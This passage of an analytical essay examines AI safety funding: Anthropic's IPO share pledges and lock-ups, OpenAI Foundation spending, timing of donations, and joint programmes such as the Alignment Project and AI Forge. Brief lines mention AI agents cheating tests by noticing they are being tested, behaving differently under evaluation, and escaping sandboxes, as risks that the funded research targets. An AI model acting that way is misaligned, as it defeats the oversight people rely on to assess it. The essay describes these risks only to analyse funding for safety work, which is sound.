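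Applying for grants also takes applicants' time. If each of grantmaking.ai's 581 applicants spent three hours on a proposal, they spent about 1,700 hours in total, or 53 for every project that got money. Sharing applications between funders reduces this waste. Lightcone Commons imported recent applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so people whom one funder had turned down could be considered by others without writing a new proposal.

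Funders' errors are the hardest thing to compare, because a funder sees what its grantees achieve but rarely learns what the rejected applicants would have done. Anyone can look up a Manifund project a year later and ask whether it worked, but outsiders cannot see most of AISTOF's grants. Publicity can also make reviewers less frank, particularly in a field where applicants may later become evaluators. Lightcone Commons tries to avoid this by letting evaluators decide which funders and colleagues can read their assessments. Blunt criticism can then reach funders, but applicants who could correct a mistake don't see it.

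## How shares in AI companies become donations

The money these evaluators and grantmakers distribute comes largely from Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who first got rich from Facebook and Skype respectively. Shares in AI companies may soon supply much more. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The shares that the company, its founders and its employees had promised to give away were worth more than $370 billion at the closing price on 4 December. Published figures account for only a few billion dollars' worth of these shares reaching charities so far, and nobody knows how much of the rest will go to AI safety.

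### One employee's shares

Suppose an engineer, Nora, joined Anthropic in 2022 and was promised 100,000 shares. The shares vest, becoming hers in stages as she keeps working there. She pledges 40,000 of them to charity. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in this pledge programme, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

Pledging shares does not transfer them. When Nora donates, she will probably use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity that specialises in running such accounts. She permanently gives up the shares and gets her tax deduction immediately, then recommends over the following years which charities should receive the money. American law sets no deadline for those recommendations. Daffy is one of the providers Anthropic works with, according to an Associated Press report on KSL.

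Anthropic then adds three of its own shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff like Nora. Employees whose offer letters date from 17 May 2024 or later get a one-to-one match, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Anthropic adds 120,000 shares to Nora's 40,000, so her account holds 160,000, worth about $20 million at $126 each. A colleague who joined in 2025 and gave the same number would have about $10 million to direct.

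The matching shares are Class N shares, which carry no votes but become ordinary Class A shares when sold. Nora also gains a little influence over Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees hold a special class of shares with no economic value, which gives them votes on certain matters almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity.

Finally, the donor-advised fund sells the shares and Nora recommends a grant, perhaps to Redwood Research. Before the listing, holders generally had to wait for Anthropic to arrange a sale. In April 2026 the company let some holders sell at $25.91 a share. According to Protos, the sellers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy.

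### The lock-up

Listing made the shares easy to price but not yet easy to sell. A lock-up is the period after a listing in which insiders may not sell their shares, and often may not give them away. Anthropic's ends in steps, for which the German stock-market site aktiencheck.de gives dates in *Anthropic Aktie*:

| Date | Most shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
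| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Two trading days after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| After the results for early 2027, or 17 May 2027 at the latest | 3.0 billion |

Smaller releases follow later in 2027. The numbers are upper limits for employees and investors of all kinds, most of whom have promised nothing to charity.

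Employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the first set of results. From then on they need a written trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many must also wait 60 days between making the plan and selling, twice the legal minimum. KSL reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

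The seven founders face a longer lock-up of up to 365 days, but Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes an exception that lets them transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings by mid-May 2027. They own roughly 1.7 billion shares, so the exception covers about 490 million, worth $62 billion at $126 each. If the founders donate little in 2027, the lock-up will only partly explain the delay.

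### Promised, given and ready to spend

Anthropic's share price has moved so much that any total for the value of pledged shares needs a date. On the first day of trading the shares reached $115.10. By 25 November they had fallen as low as $73.85, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They closed at $126.00 on 4 December, as aktiencheck.de reported in a second article, also titled *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The value of a pledge could therefore rise 70 per cent in nine days even if the number of shares pledged stayed the same.

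The most widely quoted total, about $156 billion, comes from TechCrunch. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* breaks this down, at a share price of about $95, into $80 billion for a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in employees' pledges and $53 billion for the company's match. These add up to $156 billion, so the total leaves out the founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their equity. KSL values that promise at $112 billion at the listing price.

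The table converts all four promises into shares and values them at the price on 4 December, at half that price and at double.

| Promise | Shares | At $63 | At $126 | At $252 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1,350M | $85B | $170B | $340B |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850M | $54B | $107B | $214B |
| Company match | 550M | $35B | $69B | $139B |
| Employees' pledges | 240M | $15B | $30B | $60B |
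| Total | 2,990M | $188B | $377B | $753B |

Some founders may also have pledged through the employee programme, so the four rows may count some shares twice. Any overlap is probably small, because Anthropic has said that roughly 20 per cent of its shares will go to the public good, and the four rows add up to about 18 per cent of its roughly 17 billion shares. Without the founders, they would add up to only 10 per cent.

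The founders' pledges are the largest but also the weakest. They are voluntary and revocable, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold about $280 million of shares to the banks that ran the listing, The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports. If they gave the pledged 80 per cent of that cash now, they would donate about $450 million between them.

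The Public Benefit Fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the shares it holds have not left Anthropic's control. If Anthropic's value rises more than 50 per cent above its level at the listing (a share price of about $124.50), the board may add another 2 per cent of the company to the fund, and it may do so again after further rises. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the board can decide against a top-up. The shares closed just above the $124.50 threshold on 4 December, and a top-up would be worth about $43 billion. A share price of $252 would have passed at least two such thresholds, so the figures in the table's last column may be too low.

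Anthropic's match is firmer, because the company has reserved shares for pledges that employees made before 30 September. But it owes those shares only if the employees donate, so when one person backs out, charities can lose up to four times what that person pledged. The match is a little over twice the size of the pledges, so early employees with the three-to-one match probably made nearly two thirds of the pledges.

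Some gifts are complete. Employees donated shares in August, and in October Anthropic matched them with about 28 million Class N shares, which it valued at $2 billion. The employees gave between 9 million and 28 million shares, depending on the mix of matching ratios. Together, the gifts and the match were worth $5 billion to $7 billion on 4 December, less than 2 per cent of the table's total. Charities cannot spend all of this today, because it includes shares that donor-advised funds have not yet sold and money that donors have not yet directed to anyone.

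#### The part that will go to AI safety

Most of the cash Anthropic itself has promised so far is for things other than AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The company also gave San Francisco $50 million, and TNW lists $200 million for work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. Anthropic has barred the Public Benefit Fund from paying for lobbying or political contributions, which rules out some of the advocacy that critics think safety donors neglect.

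Employees may choose differently. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of their money will go to AI safety research and to organisations connected with effective altruism. But effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are preparing for Anthropic money. More concretely, the Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees who have promised at least 10 per cent of their income through Giving What We Can, an effective altruist pledge. That is equivalent to little more than 1 per cent of the company's roughly 5,300 employees. The count may still understate the movement's influence, because the earliest employees own the most shares and get a more generous donation match.

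Suppose that donors pay out 10 per cent of the combined value of the employees' pledges and the match each year, or about $10 billion at $126 a share. AI safety would get $500 million a year if it received 5 per cent of that, and $5 billion if it received half, compared with the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table for all of 2026. Halving the share price would halve either sum, but changing the guess about donors' preferences from 5 per cent to half raises the sum tenfold.

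### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's shares can fund donations more directly, because a foundation already owns many of them. When OpenAI changed its legal form in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation announced that it would spend $25 billion on health and "AI resilience". OpenAI uses the second term for practical protection against harm from AI, and compared it to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. The term covers much AI safety work, but also defences that most safety funders would leave to companies and governments.

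The foundation announced $25 billion but set no date for spending it. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, much of it on health, for which it hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving. Because the foundation had not published a figure for AI safety, Manifund estimated one of $250 million for this year, which is 1 per cent of the announced sum.

The foundation has three people working on AI safety, so $250 million comes to about $83 million per person, more than three times the figure for Coefficient's AI staff. It must either make very large grants or rely on other organisations to divide the money. It could be much easier to assess if it published the purpose, date and amount paid for each grant. Until then, a charity planning its budget can't tell how much of the $250 million is still available.

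### How solid is $37 billion a year?

Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the best-known forecast of AI philanthropy in May 2026. She estimated the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assumed that a tenth would be given away each year, which comes to $37 billion a year. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving puts the figure at roughly $40 billion, but TNW points out that this is essentially based on her model, so it doesn't confirm her estimate.

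The asset figure still looks well supported. At $126 a share, the four Anthropic promises are worth slightly more than Ransohoff's total, before adding the OpenAI Foundation.

The payout rate is much more doubtful. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their assets a year and sets no minimum for individual donor-advised funds. At 5 per cent, $370 billion in assets would produce $18.5 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation's planned spending for 2026 is less than 1 per cent of what its stake was worth a year earlier, and at that rate the same assets would produce under $3 billion. A new foundation with unlisted shares will start slowly, so this rate is too low to assume for the long run, but payouts could be that low for the next year or two.

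Earlier technology fortunes also give some reason for doubt. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects a sense of peril to make AI donors give more urgently. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, also expects them to give quickly. His company makes money from donors' accounts, which may bias him, but he can see what its customers do.

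Ransohoff thinks giving could approach $100 billion a year if valuations double and donors pay out faster. Donors would have to give away 13.5 per cent of $740 billion in assets each year to reach that amount. Ransohoff also treats the money as an addition to what others give. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding a field because Anthropic's employees had started funding it, some of the employees' donations would only replace Coefficient Giving's.

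Even the lower figures are very large compared with the safety field's budget. If AI safety received 5 per cent of Ransohoff's $37 billion, it would get $1.85 billion a year, the same amount Manifund's table gives for the whole field in 2026.

### Buying into AI companies to pay for safety

Some safety donors owned AI shares long before the listing. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic. Its first investors paid the equivalent of 26 cents a share, so $1 million invested then would have been worth about $485 million on 4 December.

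One objection is that this money helped build the systems that safety organisations now worry about. The usual reply is that somebody else would have invested anyway, and might have cared less about safety. This reply is weaker for early investors. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on Nasdaq today pays another shareholder and hardly changes Anthropic's plans. In 2021 the money went to a new company with few other backers, so an early investor can't easily claim to have been an important voice for safety without also having helped the company grow faster. Tallinn himself said in 2023 that he wasn't sure Anthropic, or anyone else, should be doing such dangerous work.

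The shares also give their owner a reason to hope for an AI boom and to play down the risks. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally. They did not disclose which nonprofit. The move removes their private gain, but if the nonprofit sells its shares to pay for grants, it can still make more grants when Anthropic does well.

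Holding so much in one company is also risky. For years, Anthropic shareholders who wanted to diversify had few ways to do so, because their contracts generally barred them from selling their shares or borrowing against them. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, FTX and Alameda Research, had also invested early in Anthropic. After the two companies collapsed, the bankruptcy estate sold the shares to pay creditors, and charities gained nothing from the shares' later rise in value.

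The best argument for holding AI shares is that they may pay out most when safety money is most useful, which effective altruists call mission hedging. Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a dollar for safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. A dollar in AI shares becomes $2 if it is fast and 50 cents if it is slow. A dollar in a broad index fund becomes $1.25 either way, so the average return is the same. The good done is then

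AI shares: ½ · (2 · 3) + ½ · (0.5 · 1) = 3.25

Index fund: ½ · (1.25 · 3) + ½ · (1.25 · 1) = 2.5.

The AI shares do 30 per cent more good than the index fund. Suppose instead that safety money matters three times as much when the shares crash, perhaps because a company short of cash cuts its own safety work. Then the shares score only 1.75 and do 30 per cent less good than the fund. So the case for mission hedging depends on why AI shares would fall.

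### When AI shares fall

TNW worries that budgets for scrutiny will follow AI share prices. This worry is most serious in the second situation, when the case for auditing AI grows as the shares fall. Donors to AI safety have long depended on technology shares. In 2022, for instance, a fall in Facebook's share price had already reduced Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth when FTX collapsed, which made it harder for Open Philanthropy to replace the lost funding. Donors' dependence on shares in the companies under scrutiny is new.

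Anthropic's first weeks as a listed company are poor evidence that its share price tracks the need for scrutiny. The shares fell by a third in November during a wider sell-off in technology shares, with interest rates rising, and nothing suggests that AI became much safer that week. On 30 November the shares rose 16 per cent. Amodei had just announced that Anthropic would delay training its next large model by six weeks for safety reasons, and aktiencheck.de suggested that investors took this as a sign of strength. But Anthropic also joined a set of global share indexes that day, so the safety news may have had little to do with the rise. This supports a weaker version of TNW's worry, that safety budgets could swing for reasons unrelated to safety.

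How much a fall in AI share prices would reduce AI safety funding depends on how much of the money comes from AI shares. In Manifund's table for 2026, only the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million clearly does, which is 14 per cent of the total. If AI shares lost half their value and donors cut their giving in proportion, the field would lose about 7 per cent of its budget, or somewhat more once Tallinn's and Moskovitz's holdings are counted. If the field grew to $6 billion a year, with $4.5 billion from AI shares, the same crash would cut its budget by $2.25 billion, or 38 per cent. The remaining $3.75 billion would still be about twice the 2026 budget, but organisations that had hired people in the expectation of $6 billion would have to let many of them go.

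Donors can avoid most of this risk by selling early. Once a donor-advised fund has swapped its Anthropic shares for an index fund or cash, a crash in Anthropic's share price does it little harm. Owning shares in several AI companies helps less, because they often fall together. On 4 December, however, after a report that OpenAI had missed revenue targets, Anthropic rose to a record while Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft fell. The founders are least able to protect their gifts, because the lock-up prevents them from selling most of their shares for up to a year.

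A donor who had sold at the listing would have missed the rise in the share price from $83 to $126. But halving its budget would hurt a charity with salaries to pay more than doubling it would help, because the charity can't usefully double its staff so quickly.

### Giving now or later

Most of the new donors can't give much before spring 2027. Those who can must decide whether to give before the others do. If the benefit of safety spending grows with the logarithm of the total, as in the example of Rosa, Sam and Tess, then the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total. If yearly funding rises from $1.5 billion to $6 billion, a dollar given later would do a quarter as much good as a dollar given now.

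A donor who waits can invest the money in the meantime, but waiting is better only if the money more than quadruples. Over three years, that takes a return of about 59 per cent a year.

Anthropic shares have beaten that. They rose from $25.91 in the February 2026 funding round to $126 in December, almost five times as much. It would be a mistake to conclude that safety donors should therefore hold on to them, because the rise that enriches one donor enriches the others too. Let x be the later share price as a multiple of today's, and suppose that funding will then consist of $1.5 billion from older sources plus $4.5 billion · x from AI shares. Someone who keeps a dollar's worth of shares will have x dollars to give, and each will do 1.5/(1.5 + 4.5x) as much good as a dollar today. Multiplied together, that comes to

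x / (1 + 3x).

On these assumptions, AI shares kept to give to AI safety later do 0.25 times as much as they could do today if their price stays the same, 0.29 times as much if it doubles, and 0.32 times as much if it rises tenfold. The figure never reaches a third, however well the shares perform, so keeping them wastes at least two thirds of what they could do today.

The assumptions could fail in two ways. AI may become so much more dangerous that a dollar spent on safety does more good later, and four times as much good would be enough to make up for an unchanged share price. The newcomers may also give mostly to other causes, in which case the field's funding would never reach $6 billion and a later dollar would keep more of its value.

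A bigger difficulty is whether organisations can use the money now. The logarithmic curve implies that an extra million always buys some useful work, but a research group can take on only as many new people as its managers can supervise. If spending per person stayed the same, growing from $1.5 billion to $6 billion in three years would mean increasing staff by 59 per cent every year. More people would also be needed to give the money away. The 140 people in Manifund's table direct about $13 million each in 2026, and at that rate it would take more than 450 people to direct $6 billion.

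These limits are a reason to give early to work that eases them, such as training researchers, starting organisations and developing managers. GiveDirectly, a global health charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, offers a model. In 2026 it secured investments to build up its supply of phones, because it could not pass on a sudden increase in donations to people without them. An established safety group that already has all the staff it can manage gains less from an early gift, but it can save the money in case AI shares fall.

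Donors who can already use their money can also spend faster now and leave later needs to the new donors. Coefficient Giving seems to be doing this. In July, Berger said it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted "to spend faster in response to these trends", and that he did not expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. The plan makes sense if Anthropic's shareholders take over some of the costs. If their shares crash first, or if they prefer other causes, the organisations Coefficient helped expand will ask it for money it has already spent.

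## Programmes that governments, AI developers and donors pay for together

Governments and AI developers also pay for AI safety work, partly through joint programmes with private donors. The backers of such a programme have different aims, and it can pay only for work that all of them are willing to support.

### What each party wants

Donors often look for work that nobody else will pay for. Alexander Berger told Smith that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical case but neither majority support among voters nor an obvious market. He also wants donors to build up technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate AI, partly because regulators could later hire the people who have it. Jaan Tallinn goes further and wants to restrict AI. Manifund lists speed limits, off-switches, liability laws and veto committees among his priorities.

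Governments fund these programmes for security and economic benefits. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, funding alignment research will encourage public confidence in AI as the technology changes public services, and strengthen Britain's position in AI research. The American programme AI Forge has a military purpose. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wants AI systems that work reliably in life-or-death situations and at speeds too fast for people to supervise. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) explains that industry underfunds this research because it brings no immediate commercial return, which is another example of the public-good problem.

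Developers say they want better safety methods and independent tests that follow common standards, as the Frontier Model Forum argues in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The Forum is an industry association whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. DARPA also offers companies credibility with national security agencies and a chance to help shape how AI systems are verified. These are DARPA's selling points, so they are better evidence of what DARPA thinks companies want than of what companies actually want. Still, developers have an obvious interest in rules they find acceptable, and a company that helped design a test will probably find it easier to pass.

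Governments, AI developers and donors can all support research on understanding, controlling and testing AI models. A donor may pay for it to prevent a catastrophe, a ministry because it wants to use AI in public services, and a developer because it has models to sell. Work that argues for slowing or restricting AI falls outside these shared interests, as does most criticism of a particular backer.

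A donor who favours restrictions on AI may still do well to join a shared programme. Suppose she values a pound spent campaigning for speed limits on AI development at 1, and a pound spent on research into controlling AI agents at 0.6. If a developer adds a pound because she gave one, the two pounds of research are worth 1.2 to her, more than the campaign's 1. If the developer would have paid anyway, her pound adds only 0.6, and she should have funded the campaign.

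### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million and ten backers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026, six more had joined, including OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department, and total funding had reached £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives OpenAI's share as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers' amounts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rest came from taxpayers, developers or donors.

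AWS provides computing power, AISI's researchers advise the projects, and private funders can invest in for-profit applicants in return for shares.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the programme and publishes its research priorities. *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger collective security even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try to. Policy research is eligible if it fits these priorities, but neither question is about whether anyone should build such systems. Grantees can't spend the money on lobbying.

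#### Who chooses the projects

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7 per cent. The timetable allowed only a week, from 10 to 17 September 2025, to choose the shortlist. AISI's "research sponsors" reviewed the short first-stage proposals, then spent three or four weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve theirs. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), sponsors stayed off the panel so that they would not judge proposals they had helped to write.

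The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also lets each backer score applications by its own criteria, but doesn't specify how much these scores count. As backers, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore favour research that suits their own products. AISI also asks applicants, in one of its own criteria, to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators. This could be good if it leads developers to use the results, but it disadvantages research that developers would rather not see.

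The UK AI Security Institute says seven outside advisers guide the programme's research focus. They include Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero received one of the first 60 grants. Such ties are common in this field, and advising on research focus is different from choosing which projects to fund.

#### What the money has bought

If the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000. LawZero is building Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives to AI, including what an AI system should be made to forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method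 whose results should be easier to predict.

All three projects could make AI more useful as well as safer, which helps explain why governments and developers will pay for them. The projects have had little time to produce results. The programme recommends that projects last six months to two years, so many of the first grants will run into 2027 or beyond.

Recipients own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others, so AISI could let a developer use a new safety method without paying. AISI decides case by case whether a recipient may publish freely, depending on who funds the project, and tells applicants to check before releasing results. Grants usually come with standard reporting rules, while projects with venture capital may face further limits on commercial or sensitive information.

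The payment terms suit universities better than small charities. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on its progress. Suppose a charity wins £600,000 for a one-year project and spends £50,000 a month. If each payment arrives a month after the charity claims it, the charity must cover about £100,000 itself before the first payment. AISI will consider one advance payment only in exceptional cases. A charity doesn't have this problem when a foundation pays a year's grant up front.

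In February the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer of 2026. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* told applicants, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. One possible cause is that Geoffrey Irving and other alignment researchers left for Resolution, whose $160 million grant is several times what the Alignment Project has awarded.

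### Three programmes with different people in charge

The Frontier Model Forum's founding members started the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations also contributed. The fund pays for independent research and tests, but the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes the fund's mission as "aligned with" the Forum's own. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. The Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the developers' association now manages a fund for research on their models.

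The AI Safety Fund has handed out most of its money and named no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the remainder will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. The fund changed managers because Meridian closed. Nobody has refilled it, and a likely reason is that its founders now give elsewhere. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all back the Alignment Project, and Google DeepMind is helping to pay for a joint call on multi-agent safety.

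That call is for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. Google DeepMind is funding it with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. They offer up to $10 million in total, through one- or two-year grants in two tiers, one up to $300,000 and the other from $300,000 to $1 million. Applications closed in August 2026, and the funders had announced no winners by November.

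AI Forge gives developers their most direct influence over research priorities. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI. In January 2026 eight frontier developers met AI chiefs from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies and agreed on a list of research problems, which DARPA plans to update every six months. Only American universities can lead projects, so METR and Redwood cannot. Matthew Marge, the DARPA programme manager, promised projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026). The second call for proposals offers about $1.5 million per project.

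Researchers in AI Forge will get access to powerful models and large amounts of computing. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* reports that, in return, their universities should expect to share the resulting intellectual property with the other participants, preferably as open source. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

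| Programme | Who pays | Who sets priorities | Who runs it | Rights in the results | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 16 public bodies, developers and donors | UK AISI, with outside advisers | UK AISI | Recipient owns them; the project has a free licence | Over £27M |
| AI Safety Fund | 4 developers, 3 foundations and Tallinn | Follows the Forum's mission | Meridian, then the Forum | – | Over $10M |
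| Multi-agent call | 2 parts of Google, a public agency and 2 foundations | The funders | – | – | Up to $10M |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF, with computing and models from developers | Developers and government agencies | A nonprofit administrator | Shared among participants | About $1.5M per project |

Much of AI Forge's list would be familiar to a safety donor: secure sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do), ways to stop or redirect an agent mid-task, and tests that an agent can't cheat by noticing that it is being tested. But DARPA also hopes the research will speed up the adoption of AI by companies and federal agencies. Whether that is good for safety depends on what would happen otherwise. If the armed forces are going to use AI agents anyway, better sandboxes make accidents less likely. If they are holding back because the agents are unreliable, the same research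 could lead them to put AI in charge of dangerous tasks sooner. AI Forge's backers can agree on the research without settling this question, but a donor who wants to slow AI down has to consider it.

### Nvidia's gift of computing power

In October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers computing time worth $50 million a year for five years, to be provided through its British cloud partners. The $250 million total is far larger than the Alignment Project, but none of it is cash. Part of the computing time will go to projects at Oxford, University College London (UCL) and Imperial College London, and most will go to other British researchers working on the safety and security of AI agents.

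Donated computing is as good as cash only if it replaces computing that the recipient would have bought. If a laboratory planned to spend $2 million on computing and receives $5 million worth, it can use the $2 million it saves to pay salaries. The other $3 million worth lets it run experiments that it had not thought worth paying for, so it is probably worth less than $3 million to the laboratory. The donor also chooses how to value the gift. If Nvidia values an hour of computing at $4 and the laboratory could have bought it elsewhere for $2, every $50 million of computing, by Nvidia's valuation, saves the laboratory at most $25 million.

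Computing time also cannot pay wages. If each researcher used $250,000 worth a year, 200 researchers would use up $50 million in a year. Employing them at $150,000 each would cost another $30 million a year, which would have to come from universities, the government or donors. The pledge will therefore be most useful to groups that already have researchers but are short of computing.

Nvidia has commercial reasons to support AI safety research in Britain. In September 2025, it announced that it and its partners would invest up to £11 billion in British data centres containing up to 120,000 Nvidia chips (Nvidia, 2025). The whole safety pledge is less than 2 per cent of that sum, and it gets researchers using Nvidia's chips and its partners' data centres. One recipient, UCL's SOFAIR laboratory, works on new open-source AI designs and easier ways to develop and deploy AI. Nvidia has reserved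 the computing for safety and security research, but such research may be hard to separate there from work that makes AI more capable.

### A prize for inspecting a rival

SFF offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections, in which frontier developers inspect one another. The inspections should look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as leaks from a laboratory or an AI system escaping from its sandbox. The prize has no deadline or formal application, but anyone planning an inspection can ask in advance whether it would qualify. SFF will also consider grants to help prepare an inspection.

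Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders. If the others give x million dollars, up to 10, the prize in millions is

5 + x + x/2 = 5 + 1.5x.

If others give $4 million, Tallinn adds $2 million and the prize reaches $11 million. If others give $10 million, the prize reaches its full $20 million, half of it from Tallinn.

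Even a $20 million prize is tiny for the companies involved. Anthropic was worth about $2.1 trillion at its share price on 4 December, so the prize is about a thousandth of 1 per cent of its value. An inspection could also reveal a developer's secrets to its rivals. If it had a 2 per cent chance of leaking something worth $1 billion, the expected loss would be $20 million, which would cancel out the whole prize.

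The prize looks much larger when compared with the cost of an inspection. METR and Redwood's search for weaknesses at OpenAI needed only two people for three weeks. Even the minimum prize of $5 million could pay for a much bigger team, an independent supervisor and the lawyers needed to agree on what the inspectors may see. The prize might therefore persuade developers that already want inspections but haven't arranged them, or help staff who need a reason to propose them to their managers, but it won't persuade a company that is afraid of its rivals.

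Agreeing on an exchange could reduce that fear. If only one developer is inspected, it gives a competitor information and gets none back. If two developers inspect each other on the same terms, both learn about their own weaknesses, and both have secrets to lose, which gives each a reason to protect the other's. A prize for starting inspections encourages someone to propose such an exchange, but because it rewards the start, SFF will have to make sure that it doesn't pay for a superficial inspection.

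### What public money does badly and well

Public programmes depend on politicians' priorities. AI Forge carries out a commitment in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and a later administration may not care about it. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the new administration renamed it and gave its mission more emphasis on standards and innovation. Even without a change of government, AISI dropped its plans for a second Alignment Project round within six months of announcing them. Researchers who had prepared proposals for the summer had to look for other funding.

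Governments also struggle to keep their experts, as Berger pointed out. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these staff can earn more by going back to industry or joining a well-funded nonprofit. The public loses less if those who leave, as Irving did, keep publishing and advising officials, but AISI still has to replace people who know how government works.

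The rules that protect taxpayers' money exclude some good applicants and slow others down. The lead applicant for an Alignment Project grant needs an employment contract with the host institution, so most doctoral students can't lead a project. A researcher who moves to another university loses the grant. An organisation that sells goods or services may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 of certain British subsidies in three years. Each American university could send only one response to AI Forge's request for information, and a senior official had to approve it. Such rules make fraud and favouritism harder, but a small AI safety charity may choose a smaller private grant instead.

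Access is the strongest reason to involve governments. UK AISI has priority access to leading models, and AI Forge can connect researchers with intelligence agencies and their problems, which no foundation can do. A government can also require outside audits by law, which matters because developers can withdraw access they gave voluntarily.

Public money also doesn't depend on one donor's wealth. A crash in AI shares would not directly cut UK AISI's budget, and a government department won't go bankrupt as FTX did. The institute is therefore more secure than its grantees, who can lose a funding round while it continues to operate.

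Because voters can remove a government, it has more right than a few rich donors to decide which AI risks a country should accept. That legitimacy may also make it easier for other countries to join a programme, as Canada and Australia did with the Alignment Project. But a government can use the same authority to prioritise rapid AI development. DARPA wants AI Forge to support "American AI dominance", and anyone seeking money for research on limiting the speed of AI development will probably have to ask the donor Jaan Tallinn.

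## Keeping safety research and audits independent of whoever pays

DARPA funds work that could speed up the use of AI, while Jaan Tallinn funds work that could slow it down. Even if the researchers funded by each report every result honestly, the public will learn little about questions that no payer wanted studied. Separation rules are meant to keep a payer's financial interest from influencing research, audits or policy work, but they differ in which kind of influence they block.

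### How money biases honest work

Suppose a developer hires an auditor to assess a new model. The developer asks whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because it expects a reassuring answer, but doesn't ask whether the model behaves differently when it notices a test. The auditor's answer may be correct, but readers of the report may still form too high an opinion of the model.

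She also needs the developer's cooperation. The developer can withdraw her access to its model, records and staff, and her contract may let it remove confidential information from her report. If it removes a finding that is both confidential and embarrassing, outsiders can't tell which was the reason.

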